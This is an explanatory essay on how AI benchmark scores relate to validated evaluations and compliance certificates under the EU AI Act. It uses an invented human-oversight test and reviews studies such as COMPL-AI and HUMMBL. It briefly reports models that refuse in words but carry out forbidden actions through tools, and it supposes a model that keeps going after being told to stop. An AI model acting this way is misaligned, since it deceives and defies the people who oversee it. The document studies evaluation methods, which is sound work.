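# Proxy benchmarks, validated evaluations and compliance certification in AI governance

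## Benchmark, validated evaluation and certificate: the basic terms

An AI benchmark is a set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The earliest benchmarks measured the performance of computer hardware and helped customers choose among a growing range of machines, according to *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). In the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, paid for a standard test of speech-to-text systems, and researchers adopted benchmarks because they could now check their progress far more often. Today regulators, auditors, buyers and company boards also see the scores. The scores often come with a claim of governance relevance, meaning that the result should inform a decision one of these people has to make.

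Take an invented case. A developer reports that its model scored 92% on a human-oversight test. The test has 200 multiple-choice items. Each item describes an AI system at work and a person who tells it to stop, change course or hand over. The model picks one of four continuations, and a script compares its choice with an answer key. The model matched the key 184 times. People will draw at least three claims from that figure:

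- This model did better than the one that scored 85%.
- A hospital can use a system built on this model to schedule its operating theatres, because the system will give way when a manager overrides it.
- This product meets the rules on human oversight.

Each claim requires a different instrument. The comparison requires the two scores, equal test conditions and a rough estimate of the error margin. The claim about the hospital requires evidence that written answers correlate with behaviour when scheduling operating theatres. For the claim about rules, somebody has to write the rules down and somebody with recognised authority has to check the product against them.

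### The three instruments

A *proxy benchmark* is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule whose score stands in for something it does not measure directly. The invented test measures agreement with an answer key as a proxy for respect for human oversight. On its own, a proxy benchmark can support a comparison, such as that model A matched the key more often than model B under the conditions tested.

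A *validated evaluation* is a test procedure backed by evidence that its results support a stated conclusion for a stated use. For the hospital, the conclusion might be that the scheduling system yields to a manager's override at least 99 times in 100, and the use would be scheduling at that hospital, with its own software and managers. The same 200 items could serve as the test if someone first showed that scores on them predict what systems do when a manager steps in. A later section covers what counts as evidence.

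*Compliance certification* is a formal statement by a certification body that a named product, process or organisation meets written requirements, within a stated scope and period. Its vocabulary comes from the standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020). The standard defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", in detail or in general terms. An attestation is a statement, issued after a review and a decision, that fulfilment of the requirements has been demonstrated. It is called a certification when an independent third party issues it and a declaration when the supplier does, so a vendor that "certifies" its own model has made a declaration.

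According to two notes in the standard, an attestation does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee, and the document does not address the concept of compliance. The everyday phrase "compliance certification" therefore suggests more than the standard's technical vocabulary supports. A certificate records that a product met certain written requirements, but the law determines whether meeting them also counts as legal compliance.

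### Construct, reliability and construct validity

In psychology, a *construct* is the property that a test is designed to measure, and it typically cannot be observed directly. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, contrasts constructs with criteria, which can be measured directly. Accuracy in arithmetic is a criterion, while intelligence, safety and respect for human oversight are constructs.

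*Reliability* is how far a test gives the same result when someone repeats it or someone else scores it. The *Conclusion* to Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement lists four sources of noise: randomness in the model's output, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, differences between human annotators, and chance in which items were included in the test. The last is easy to estimate for the invented score. With 200 independent items, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200), or about 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 88% to 96%. A rival model that scores 85% is probably worse, but one that scores 89% may not be, unless an item-by-item comparison of the two models shows a clearer difference. Even the claim that one model did better than another therefore needs a statistical calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in language-model evaluation,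 reports that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A perfectly reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces the term to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* describes validation as assembling evidence for an intended interpretation, which no single statistic can do.

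BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, shows that a benchmark's score can measure something other than what its label names. One item reports that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may pick John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with those from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In the same check, the rankings from OR-Bench, which tests whether models turn down harmless requests, fitted its own label better than they fitted reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

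The invented oversight test can be doubted for the same reason as BBQ. A model could score 92% because it reads carefully and recognises the answer an examiner wants, but might still carry on after a manager tells it to stop when it controls a real schedule. The score alone is not enough to determine whether the model would stop.

Desai and colleagues write that few, if any, benchmarks have gone through construct validation. In their own method, they treat weak agreement between two safety benchmarks only as a reason for a closer look, because "safety" may cover several different things. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks in the review of 445 rested on a contested definition of the concept or on none, and slightly under half appeared with no reported argument or evidence for construct validity. That review covers articles from 2018 to 2024, so newer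 benchmarks may do better.

Sometimes the tests do not cover the construct at all. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, although specialised tests may exist outside the sample. Anyone who offers a general benchmark score as evidence on human oversight should show that some of the benchmark's questions are about oversight.

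### Verification and validation

Verification and validation are the most commonly confused terms in this field. Verification means checking that something meets its written specification, and validation means checking that it is fit for its intended use.

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains on behalf of eight international organisations, gives official definitions for the science of measurement. It defines *verification* as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements" and *validation* as "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". Its example of validation is a procedure that laboratories ordinarily use to measure nitrogen in water. A laboratory may also validate the procedure for human serum, but this requires separate evidence because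 serum is a different use.

Someone could verify the invented oversight test in an afternoon by confirming that it has the 200 items its specification calls for, that the answer key has no misprints, that the script counts correctly, and that the developer ran the model at the stated settings. These checks matter, and a benchmark that fails them has a serious problem. But they don't show whether 200 multiple-choice items are adequate for judging a scheduling system, which is what the hospital needs to know. According to a note in the JCGM entry, not every verification is a validation.

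ISO/IEC 17000 uses "validation" in a different, narrower sense. It defines validation as "confirmation of plausibility for a specific intended use or application" and verification as "confirmation of truthfulness", both through objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled. When the object is a claim, the two differ mainly in timing. Validation applies to claims about an intended future use, and verification to claims about past events or results already obtained. Both terms were added to the vocabulary in the 2020 edition. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17029, *Conformity assessment* (2019), sets requirements for the bodies that do this work.

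If a validation body confirms the developer's claim that its scheduling system will leave managers in control, it has found the claim plausible against specified requirements, in the ISO/IEC 17000 sense. It need not have examined whether the 92% measures respect for oversight. A testing laboratory may use the word differently. NIST's *Validation*, an entry in the US standards institute's lexicon, gives the metrology definition and cites ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Both senses are therefore used in conformity assessment, and "validated" in an AI assurance document means little until the reader knows which standard the writer had in mind. The term "validated evaluation" follows the metrology sense.

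The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went out to a vote in 2026, keeps entries for both words, and there is no sign that the two will be merged. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), a workshop on AI and measurement uncertainty concluded, among other things, that the metrology and AI communities need a shared terminology.

### Compass and certificate

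Capable researchers defend benchmarks even though a benchmark score supports little by itself. Sanmi Koyejo's 2026 essay *Compass and certificate* argues that defenders and critics have different uses in mind. Researchers use a benchmark as a compass, to check whether a change made the model better or worse. Policy people want a certificate, a score whose absolute level justifies trust in a system. A benchmark can work well as a compass but fail as a certificate.

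Koyejo's best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built fresh test sets for ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The old scores greatly overstated how accurate the models would be on new images, but they were still a good guide to which model was better. Koyejo does not claim that this always holds. The new images came from the same kind of task, and the result does not show that rankings hold when some developers train towards a test more than others do. If the maker of the 92% model had trained it on similar oversight questions and its rival had not, the comparison between the two models would be unreliable as well.

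The distinction goes back at least to 1967, when the philosopher Michael Scriven separated *formative* evaluation, which people carry out during development to improve a thing, from *summative* evaluation, which judges its merit for someone who has to decide about it. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat an analogy from Scriven's colleague Bob Stake: when the cook tastes the soup, the evaluation is formative, and when the guests taste the same soup, it is summative. Clinton and Hattie insist that any test can be interpreted either way, so it is a mistake to call the test itself formative or summative.

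Koyejo holds that formative work "runs fine on a rough signal". Scriven considered this a fallacy, because less rigorous formative evaluation makes mid-course corrections less accurate and is likely to send the project in the wrong direction. Koyejo partly concedes this by accepting that a biased signal can mislead a whole field. The argument about who bears the consequences still holds. A team that misreads its own benchmark loses a training cycle, but when an unready system passes a threshold and goes into use, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement.

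Uses of a score differ in who acts on it, the builder or an outside decision-maker, and in whether they read it as a direction or as a level. Koyejo's central point is that problems start when someone produces a score for one of these combinations and someone else uses it for another without new evidence. Koyejo calls this migration. For example, the 92% might begin as a training team's check on whether this week's model improved on last week's. A colleague in sales puts it on a slide, and a buyer copies the slide into a procurement file under "human oversight". The figure then influences whether a hospital signs a contract, although nobody has run another test.

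Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product and policy work in September 2024. The interviewees were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions, even when their own organisation had built the benchmark for a specific task. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score was not enough to secure one. The sample is small, all the interviews took place in the United States, and Koyejo co-wrote the study, so it is not independent support for the essay.

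A product team that distrusts a score can run a pilot, watch the usage data and decide afterwards. A regulator can rarely do the same, because many of its tools, such as audits, recalls and liability, work only once a system is in use and people are exposed to it. If it demands evidence beforehand instead, that evidence has to be public, comparable between companies, open to challenge and able to withstand companies tuning their systems to the rule's threshold. Koyejo leaves room for arrangements that keep deployment controlled and reversible, which would give a regulator something closer to a pilot. Without them, the regulator needs the strongest evidence and has the fewest ways to make up for weak evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* says that limits on validity are a matter of scientific quality in academic comparisons, but "a governance failure" in safety certifications and regulatory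 claims.

### Why the three do not form a ladder

"Certificate" has two meanings here. In Koyejo's essay, it is a measurement good enough to justify trust, which is close to a validated evaluation for a high-stakes use. In the ISO/IEC sense, it is a third party's statement that something meets specified requirements, and its worth depends on what those requirements are. Such a certificate doesn't necessarily rank above a validated evaluation, although Koyejo's choice of words encourages reading benchmark, validated evaluation and certificate as an ascending scale.

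Suppose a certification scheme contains the requirement "the model scores at least 90% on the human-oversight test". A certification body repeats the test under controlled conditions, gets 92% and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 17000 provides for a review of whether the testing was suitable and adequate, but the reviewer judges this against the specified requirement, and running the test is an adequate way to show that a model scores at least 90% on it. The certificate is correct, but the hospital still doesn't know what happens when a manager overrides the schedule. Had the requirement been "operators can stop the system at any time", the reviewer would have had to ask whether a multiple-choice test could show that. The people who write the scheme therefore decide, through their choice of requirement, whether the reviewer has to ask this question.

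An evaluation can just as easily be well validated without leading to a certificate. The hospital might spend three months staging overrides on a copy of its own schedule, record every failure, and check the results against what happens once the system goes live. That could be a well-validated evaluation for that system in that hospital, even though it isn't part of any certification scheme. A procurement officer at another hospital could learn a good deal from the report but would still have no statement of conformity to put in the file.

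## How a proxy benchmark produces a governance claim

In the invented case, the hospital's procurement officer may find the 92% filed under "EU AI Act, Article 14", the article on human oversight. Seven steps lead from the law to that entry. Someone starts with a legal or policy concept, picks a narrower construct to measure, writes test items, chooses a grader (the rule, person or model that turns an answer into a score) and calculates the score. Someone, often the same person, then draws up a *regulatory mapping*, a table that links test items or scores to articles of a law or clauses of a standard. The last step is the public claim.

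| Link | In the invented test | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or policy concept | Human oversight under Article 14 | The duty falls on a company or its staff, or does not apply to this system |
| Narrower construct | The model gives way when a person overrides it | It leaves out whether the person notices the problem and has a working stop control |
| Test items | 200 written scenarios with four options each | They cover only easy situations, or mostly test reading |
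| Grader | A script compares each choice with a key | The key is wrong or contestable, or the script rewards the wrong thing |
| Score | 184 of 200, or 92% | There are too few items, or the average hides the failures that matter |
| Regulatory mapping | A table row that links the score to Article 14 | A shared topic looks like a fulfilled duty |
| Public claim | "92% compliant on human oversight" | A share of test answers becomes a legal verdict |

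Later links in the chain cannot fix flaws in earlier ones. If the construct leaves out the stop control, improving the grader will not add it, and readers cannot tell from the 92% score that it is missing.

The step from concept to construct is often the hardest. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024), which turns the EU AI Act into a suite of benchmarks for language models, illustrates the difficulty with the Act's requirement that systems allow "appropriate traceability and explainability". Researchers have no suitable tool for measuring explainability, and "appropriate" does not specify a level. Lawmakers leave such terms open on purpose to give judges some discretion. A benchmark needs a fixed rule, so its developers have to choose an interpretation, and a court is free to reach a different one even if theirs is sensible.

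Answer keys raise a similar problem when experts disagree. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, reported that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. His team needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to reach acceptable agreement. Another developer found disagreement informative because people in different parts of the world have different stereotypes in mind, and wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of views. Li and colleagues also cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which came with some admission of uncertainty about the labels. Developers often respond by dropping borderline items, which makes the key more reliable but may remove the cases a regulator most wants to know about.

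### Judging documents, answering prompts, operating controls

People use "governance benchmark" for tests of different things. AIReg-Bench tests whether a model can apply the law to other people's documents, COMPL-AI tests how a model responds to prompts, and HUMMBL Governance Bench tests how an agent handles one company's control software.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge compliance. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring, and steered two thirds of the excerpts towards a violation. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data governance, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Three members of a six-person team of lawyers, law graduates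 and law students rated each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Ten language models rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared their ratings with the experts' median.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with a weighted kappa of 0.863. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. This version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a miss by one point counts a sixteenth as much as a miss by four. The experts agreed less with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure for several raters, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions.

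The figures don't show that Gemini judges compliance better than lawyers do, because they are different statistics and the median of three ratings is steadier than any one person's. The median is also the only standard of correctness in the test. On one credit-scoring excerpt the experts gave 1, 5 and 5, so a model that answered 1 would be scored as wrong as the scale allows, even though one expert gave the same rating. Leniency is a more practical worry. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts as more compliant than the median expert did, and a regulator who used it to screen documents would let violations through.

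Newer models have replaced all ten since then, so the ranking matters less than the method. Marino and colleagues call the benchmark a starting point, not "a finish line indicating readiness for deployment in legal practice". They also describe it as a snapshot of September 2025, when the courts had not yet interpreted the Act and its technical standards were unfinished. The scores don't measure whether Gemini itself complies with any requirement, because a model can be good at spotting that a document lacks a stop control and still ignore a stop control when someone uses it.

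COMPL-AI does test the model's own behaviour. Guldimann and colleagues extracted technical requirements from the duties under each of the Act's six ethical principles, matched the requirements to existing benchmarks and tested 12 models. Because a language model can fall into several legal categories, they collected the requirements for high-risk systems, general-purpose models and general-purpose models with systemic risk, and tagged each requirement by category. Users have to work out which tags apply, so anyone who averages over the whole suite is likely to include results for duties that the model's provider does not have. The suite had 27 benchmarks at launch, according to INSAIT (2024), a research institute in Sofia that helped build it. The current COMPL-AI code repository lists 23 "and growing", so a score is hard to interpret without a version and a date.

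In a footnote, Guldimann and colleagues write that COMPL-AI is "not an official auditing software for EU AI Act compliance". They add that nobody should interpret its results in a legally binding context, and that they are not affiliated with any EU government body.

HUMMBL Governance Bench is a test for agents, which are models that act through software tools. The company HUMMBL published it in 2026 as "The First Benchmark for Operational AI Agent Governance". It has 70 tasks, ten in each of seven categories, including kill switches, chains of delegated authority and limits on what an agent may execute. Each task runs in a container with HUMMBL's governance package installed, and a script checks the result. HUMMBL has a good reason to test actions, because a paper it cites found 219 cases in which models refused in words but carried out the forbidden action through a tool. The invented multiple-choice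 test would miss every such case. But the tasks only test whether an agent can work with HUMMBL's package, so an agent that does well may still mishandle another vendor's stop control.

The regulatory mapping is the weakest part. HUMMBL lists Articles 9, 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act, two functions of NIST's AI risk framework, Clauses 5 and 9 of ISO 42001 (a standard for how organisations manage AI), and two criteria from SOC 2 (a framework for auditing service companies). The table puts these provisions under the heading "Coverage" but includes none of the 70 tasks. Clause 5, for example, covers leadership, and an agent engaging a kill switch correctly ten times is not evidence of how a company's directors lead.

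HUMMBL discloses that the benchmark's tasks cover 7 of the 26 components in its package, that only 4 tasks contain adversarial scenarios, and that none tests simultaneous access. These limits all concern how well the benchmark covers HUMMBL's product, and the company gives no similar caveat about the laws and standards.

### How the COMPL-AI disclaimer got lost

A careful paper can quickly lead to a public claim about compliance. In its October 2024 launch release, INSAIT called COMPL-AI the "First EU AI Act Compliance Evaluation Framework for Generative AI". It reported that some of the strongest models "fall short of meeting regulatory requirements" and that scores of about 50% were common in the cybersecurity and fairness tests. The Act sets no pass mark for these benchmarks, so the scores alone cannot show that a model falls short of its requirements. In the same release, a European Commission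 spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, welcomed the work as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements" but did not endorse any score.

The wording became stronger in February 2025, when the partners tested distilled versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, meaning smaller models trained to imitate the large one. LatticeFlow AI, which had built the suite with INSAIT and ETH Zurich, published *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025), and INSAIT announced "Serious Compliance Gaps". The trade publication ITPro then reported, in the headline of *Looking to use DeepSeek R1 in the EU?*, that R1 is "missing key criteria to comply with the EU AI Act". The headline also shifted the claim to R1 itself, whereas the published findings were about its distilled versions.

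In February 2025, DeepSeek also could not yet have breached the duties for providers of general-purpose models. Those duties applied only from 2 August 2025, as the editors note in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The test results may well have been correct, and weak cybersecurity scores are worth knowing about, but the results could have been described more carefully. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, a news item on the original launch, called COMPL-AI an "unofficial framework" for estimating "likely compliance", and reported that leading models may meet the Act's requirements in some areas but probably not in others. That assessment still depends on the developers' reading of the law, but a buyer would know it was an estimate.

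### Why coverage is not validity

A mapping can also start from the law and look for gaps in existing tests. The analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions did this with six benchmarks that developers often cite, including BBQ and MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A language model sorted every question by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists as relevant to systemic risk. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The zeros mentioned earlier for evading oversight, self-replication and AI research come from the same count.

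Those percentages give each benchmark equal weight, and they don't add up to 100 because a question can have several labels. By raw question count, hallucination still comes first, with 104,640 questions (54% of the total), but discriminatory bias takes second place with 56,249 (29%), nearly all from BBQ. Anyone who quotes the study should state which of the two measures they are using.

To check the model judge, experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand, with more than one expert labelling a fifth of them. The researchers tested three models against these labels and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached a kappa of 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on tendencies. Overall agreement was good, but the sample was too small to show much about how well the judge recognises rare categories. Even if the full collection held a hundred questions on evading oversight, the sample would probably contain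 none of them. The zeros are still believable, because these six benchmarks consist mostly of exam, reasoning and bias questions.

Sorting questions by topic is useful for finding gaps, but it does not show that the questions measure the topic. MMLU supplied 88,648 of the hallucination questions because the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. They concede that this confuses not knowing something with making something up. With less justification, they then counted the questions on hallucination and bias as components of the risk "harmful manipulation", and arrived at 88.2% coverage for that risk. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. A company could therefore cite the 88.2% without testing whether its model can manipulate people.

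Low coverage is much stronger evidence that a benchmark suite cannot support a claim than high coverage is that it can. A suite with no questions on evading oversight cannot support a claim about it, and even if a suite has 10,000, someone still has to show that they measure it.

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues used the literature on public administration to set criteria for a benchmark that could inform a government body's decision to use an agent. The tasks should be realistic, occur in the public sector and depend on one another like steps in a process, and the results should include cost and fairness as well as performance. The researchers screened more than 1,300 papers and found 518 that presented a benchmark for agents. Of these, 308 had realistic tasks, and 94 of those also had linked steps. Only 8 of the 94 also had public-sector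 tasks, and none of the 8 reported both cost and fairness.

A language model also did this sorting, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on 54 papers. Agreement was poor on whether a benchmark follows a process (an alpha of 0.29) and better on the rest. They argue that the errors do not threaten the main result, since the model generally labelled more papers as meeting a criterion than they did. But it labelled fewer papers as relevant to the public sector (15.2%, against 23.5% for the researchers), so the true number may be higher than 8. The main result probably still holds, because only one of the 518 benchmarks reported both cost and fairness, so at most one could have met all the criteria if those two labels are about right.

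### A worked example: the "AI Governance Benchmark"

The "AI Governance Benchmark", a small self-published project, shows how the score and the grader can fail, because its author has documented the failures. Its headline is *A governance benchmark that publishes its own resolution limit*, and it scores 10 models on 15 dimensions with names such as compliance, accountability and privacy. The leading model scores 100% on safety, the first row.

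That is 10 items out of 10. The formula used earlier for the standard error gives √(1 × 0 / 10) = 0 here, as if the score were certain. The author uses the Wilson interval, which copes better with small samples and extreme scores. It contains every true success rate *p* for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error worked out from *p* itself. For a perfect score on *n* items, the condition is

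1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 3.84p/n, so p ≥ n/(n + 3.84). With 10 items the lower limit is 10/13.84, or 72.2%, which matches the reported figure. A model with a perfect safety score on 10 items might fail more than a quarter of such items in the long run. The hospital wanted the system to yield 99 times in 100. For the lower limit to reach 99%, the system would have to handle about 380 items with no failures, and those items would also have to be a fair sample of what happens in the hospital's operating theatres.

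Comparisons between models are shakier still. Seven of the 15 dimensions have only five items. The author puts the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test would reliably pick up, at about 63 percentage points for five items, and reports actual margins of 1 to 15 points. The 63 matches a standard formula:

2.8 × √(0.25/5) ≈ 0.63.

The 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a pass-or-fail item. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But this formula compares one noisy score with a fixed number. When comparing two independent noisy scores, the variance of the difference is twice as large, and the result is 2.8 × √(2 × 0.25/5), or about 89 points. Models that answer the same items tend to pass and fail together, which lowers the figure, to 63 points if the correlation is 0.5. All these figures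 are rough with five items, but a 15-point lead is too small under any of them to show that one model is better.

All ten models are statistically tied in 13 of the 15 dimensions, so the author rightly advises readers, "do not rank models on these numbers".

From the first five robustness items, the author estimated that about 24 would be enough to separate the models, and wrote them. The gap then shrank from 14.3 to 8.4 points, and the estimate rose to about 230. Each item in a five-item test is worth 20 points, so small tests easily produce large gaps, and the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

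Adding more test items would not have fixed the grader, which awarded credit for fairness and robustness when an answer contained no forbidden words. One model, a corrupted file that answered every prompt with line after line of the digit 1, topped both columns at 100%. Another model wrote that gender is "not inherently better or worse" and scored 0% because "better" was on the list. The grader was reliable in the technical sense, since running it again would produce the same absurd results. Both columns have since been regraded with a version that requires a substantive answer before the word check can award any credit, and that checks whether a phrase endorses a stereotype or only repeats the question. The corrupted model no longer has a score because it cannot be measured again.

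The author also tested a complete system built around a model, including a filter meant to block harmful requests. The filter's reported gain of 34.84 points was the largest number the project had published, but the author retracted it on 29 July 2026. In a clean run, the filter fired 6 times, not 31. The underlying model already refused the harmful requests that the filter caught, so the filter's only measurable effects were two wrongly blocked questions. The author had fitted the filter too closely to the benchmark's items. The old table also mixed results from different runs, and its rows added up to 186, not the stated total of 195.

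Another test shows how a demonstration can mislead people about a system's legal competence. The system had given a wrong answer about whether Article 27 of the AI Act applies to a private credit-scoring company. When it could search 404 articles of EU law, it got that question right, but over the whole test the search lowered its score by 9.16 points (95% interval 0.69 to 17.64). For example, when asked how AI systems should handle personal data, the system found a data-protection article about binding corporate rules and answered confidently about those rules.

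The author deserves credit for publishing all of this. Without the corrections, a buyer would see a perfect fairness score and a 35-point gain from a safety filter. But the intervals account only for chance. The author offers no evidence that the 11 items under "accountability" measure accountability, and a thousand similar items would make the score precise without providing that evidence.

### What people do with the scores

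Few of the 19 people Hardy and colleagues interviewed about benchmarks seem to treat a score as conclusive. A software developer had never seen anyone decide for or against a launch, or do anything else critical, because of a benchmark. A doctoral student working on medical benchmarks had found that multiple-choice results did not carry over to the clinic. A policy researcher thought that proxies and relative comparisons were "doable" but that assessing a model's absolute risk was much harder, because people use models in ways that no benchmark reproduces. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful to track from week to week but a poor way to compare the health of two people. This view is stricter than most of the others because it also casts doubt on comparisons between models. Many interviewees built their own tests or had people try the model. Only three of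 the 19 worked in policy, so the study is better evidence about product teams than about regulators.

Li and colleagues heard much the same from people who make benchmarks. Those who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own companies' safety decisions. They relied instead on user logs, feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. One participant hoped that safety benchmarks could put government regulation into practice and hold developers to account. Another saw many of them as part of companies' PR campaigns.

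Several of the developers did not know whether anyone used their work. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether other developers had adopted it, so he had little reason to update it. Only one of the five updated his benchmark regularly. This sample of five, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common the problem is. But if it is even fairly common, a regulator who relies on a public safety benchmark may be using one that its developers have stopped maintaining, and they may not know that the regulator uses it.

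### The case for proxies

Proxy benchmarks are still useful. They are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and every model gets the same questions. One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees said that a drop in scores before a release led his team to go back and find a mistake. An academic said that his job would be impossible without benchmarks, because they let a whole community know that it is measuring the same thing.

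Proxies are also good for finding failures. The invented model's answers differed from the answer key on 16 of 200 items. A developer can read those 16 scenarios in an hour and see whether the model would have carried on after being told to stop. The developer will also find that some are false alarms, like the sentence about gender that scored 0%. The "AI Governance Benchmark" recommends using its results in the same way.

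Vanschoren argues that benchmarks should have a formal role in regulation. General capability tests can miss a model that is unremarkable overall but will help with a cyberattack, while a safety benchmark can test for that directly. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider benchmarks when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Vanschoren proposes safety benchmarks as one input to that decision, alongside capability and reach, and would reserve expensive evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or will be used in high-risk fields. This plan partly conflicts with his own warning that less capable models can be dangerous too, since such a model might never receive the expensive evaluations. The study presents his opinion, which the Commission has not adopted as its position.

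Environmental regulators have long used this kind of instrument. Hardy and colleagues describe quality benchmarks that help assess chemicals in water by filtering out cases of negligible concern and flagging the rest for investigation. Nobody should base a final decision on these benchmarks alone. A benchmark needs little validation to flag an AI model for closer study, because that study will expose a false alarm. It needs far more to clear a model, because people may not look again after a pass.

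## How an evaluation is validated for a stated use

The hospital in the invented case wants to know whether its scheduling system will comply when a manager overrides it. Validating the 200-item test for that purpose requires an argument connecting the model's answers to the hospital's decision, with evidence for every step.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted in Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*). The same test can support one inference but not another. Samuel Messick later treated all the kinds of validity as parts of construct validity, and held that validators should also examine the consequences of using a test. From the 1990s, Michael Kane turned validation into an explicit argument, in which the validator writes down each inference between the answers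 and the decision, then checks the doubtful ones. There are usually four inferences: from answers to a score, from the score to performance on all similar items, from there to performance outside the test, and from that performance to a decision.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on validity theory for machine learning, similarly points out that even the routine inference from a benchmark score to performance on unseen data needs supporting assumptions, above all about how the data was sampled. The 200 oversight scenarios are not a random sample of the overrides that happen in hospitals, so the argument already needs evidence at Kane's second inference.

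### The decision and the claim

Suppose the hospital has to decide whether the system may run the operating-theatre schedule with one manager on duty. It needs a claim such as "at this hospital, with the current software, the system complies with at least 99 in 100 overrides", because "good on human oversight" is too vague to test.

Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, such as giving way to an override, or a construct, such as respect for human oversight. The answer determines how much evidence the claim needs. If the hospital stages overrides on its own system, it measures the criterion directly, so it mainly has to show that the staged cases cover the situations that matter and resemble ordinary working days. If it relies on the system's written answers, it also has to show that those answers predict behaviour. A claim about the construct needs still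 more, including a theory of what respect for oversight consists of and evidence that the scores match the theory's predictions.

Psychometricians disagree about whether the theory is always necessary. Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen objected to Messick's unified view in 2007, and Salaudeen and colleagues largely side with them. If a test's scores reliably predict the outcome someone cares about, the test is useful for that purpose even when nobody agrees on what it measures. If the 200 items predicted override failures, it would hardly matter to the hospital whether they measured deference or careful reading. But a prediction nobody understands may stop working without warning, for instance when a developer trains a model on similar questions and improves its answers but not its behaviour.

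### A definition of the construct

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) separates four levels of measurement. The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a term such as human oversight. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition, for example "the system stops, changes course or hands over when an authorised person tells it to, and does not resume without permission". The *measurement instrument* is the set of items and their scoring rule, and the *measurements* are the individual results. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Without an explicit definition, nobody can tell whether a disputed item is wrong or reflects a different idea of oversight.

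Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles in *Measuring what Matters*. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and with a language model, then had 29 experts code the rest. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the articles offered a widely agreed definition.

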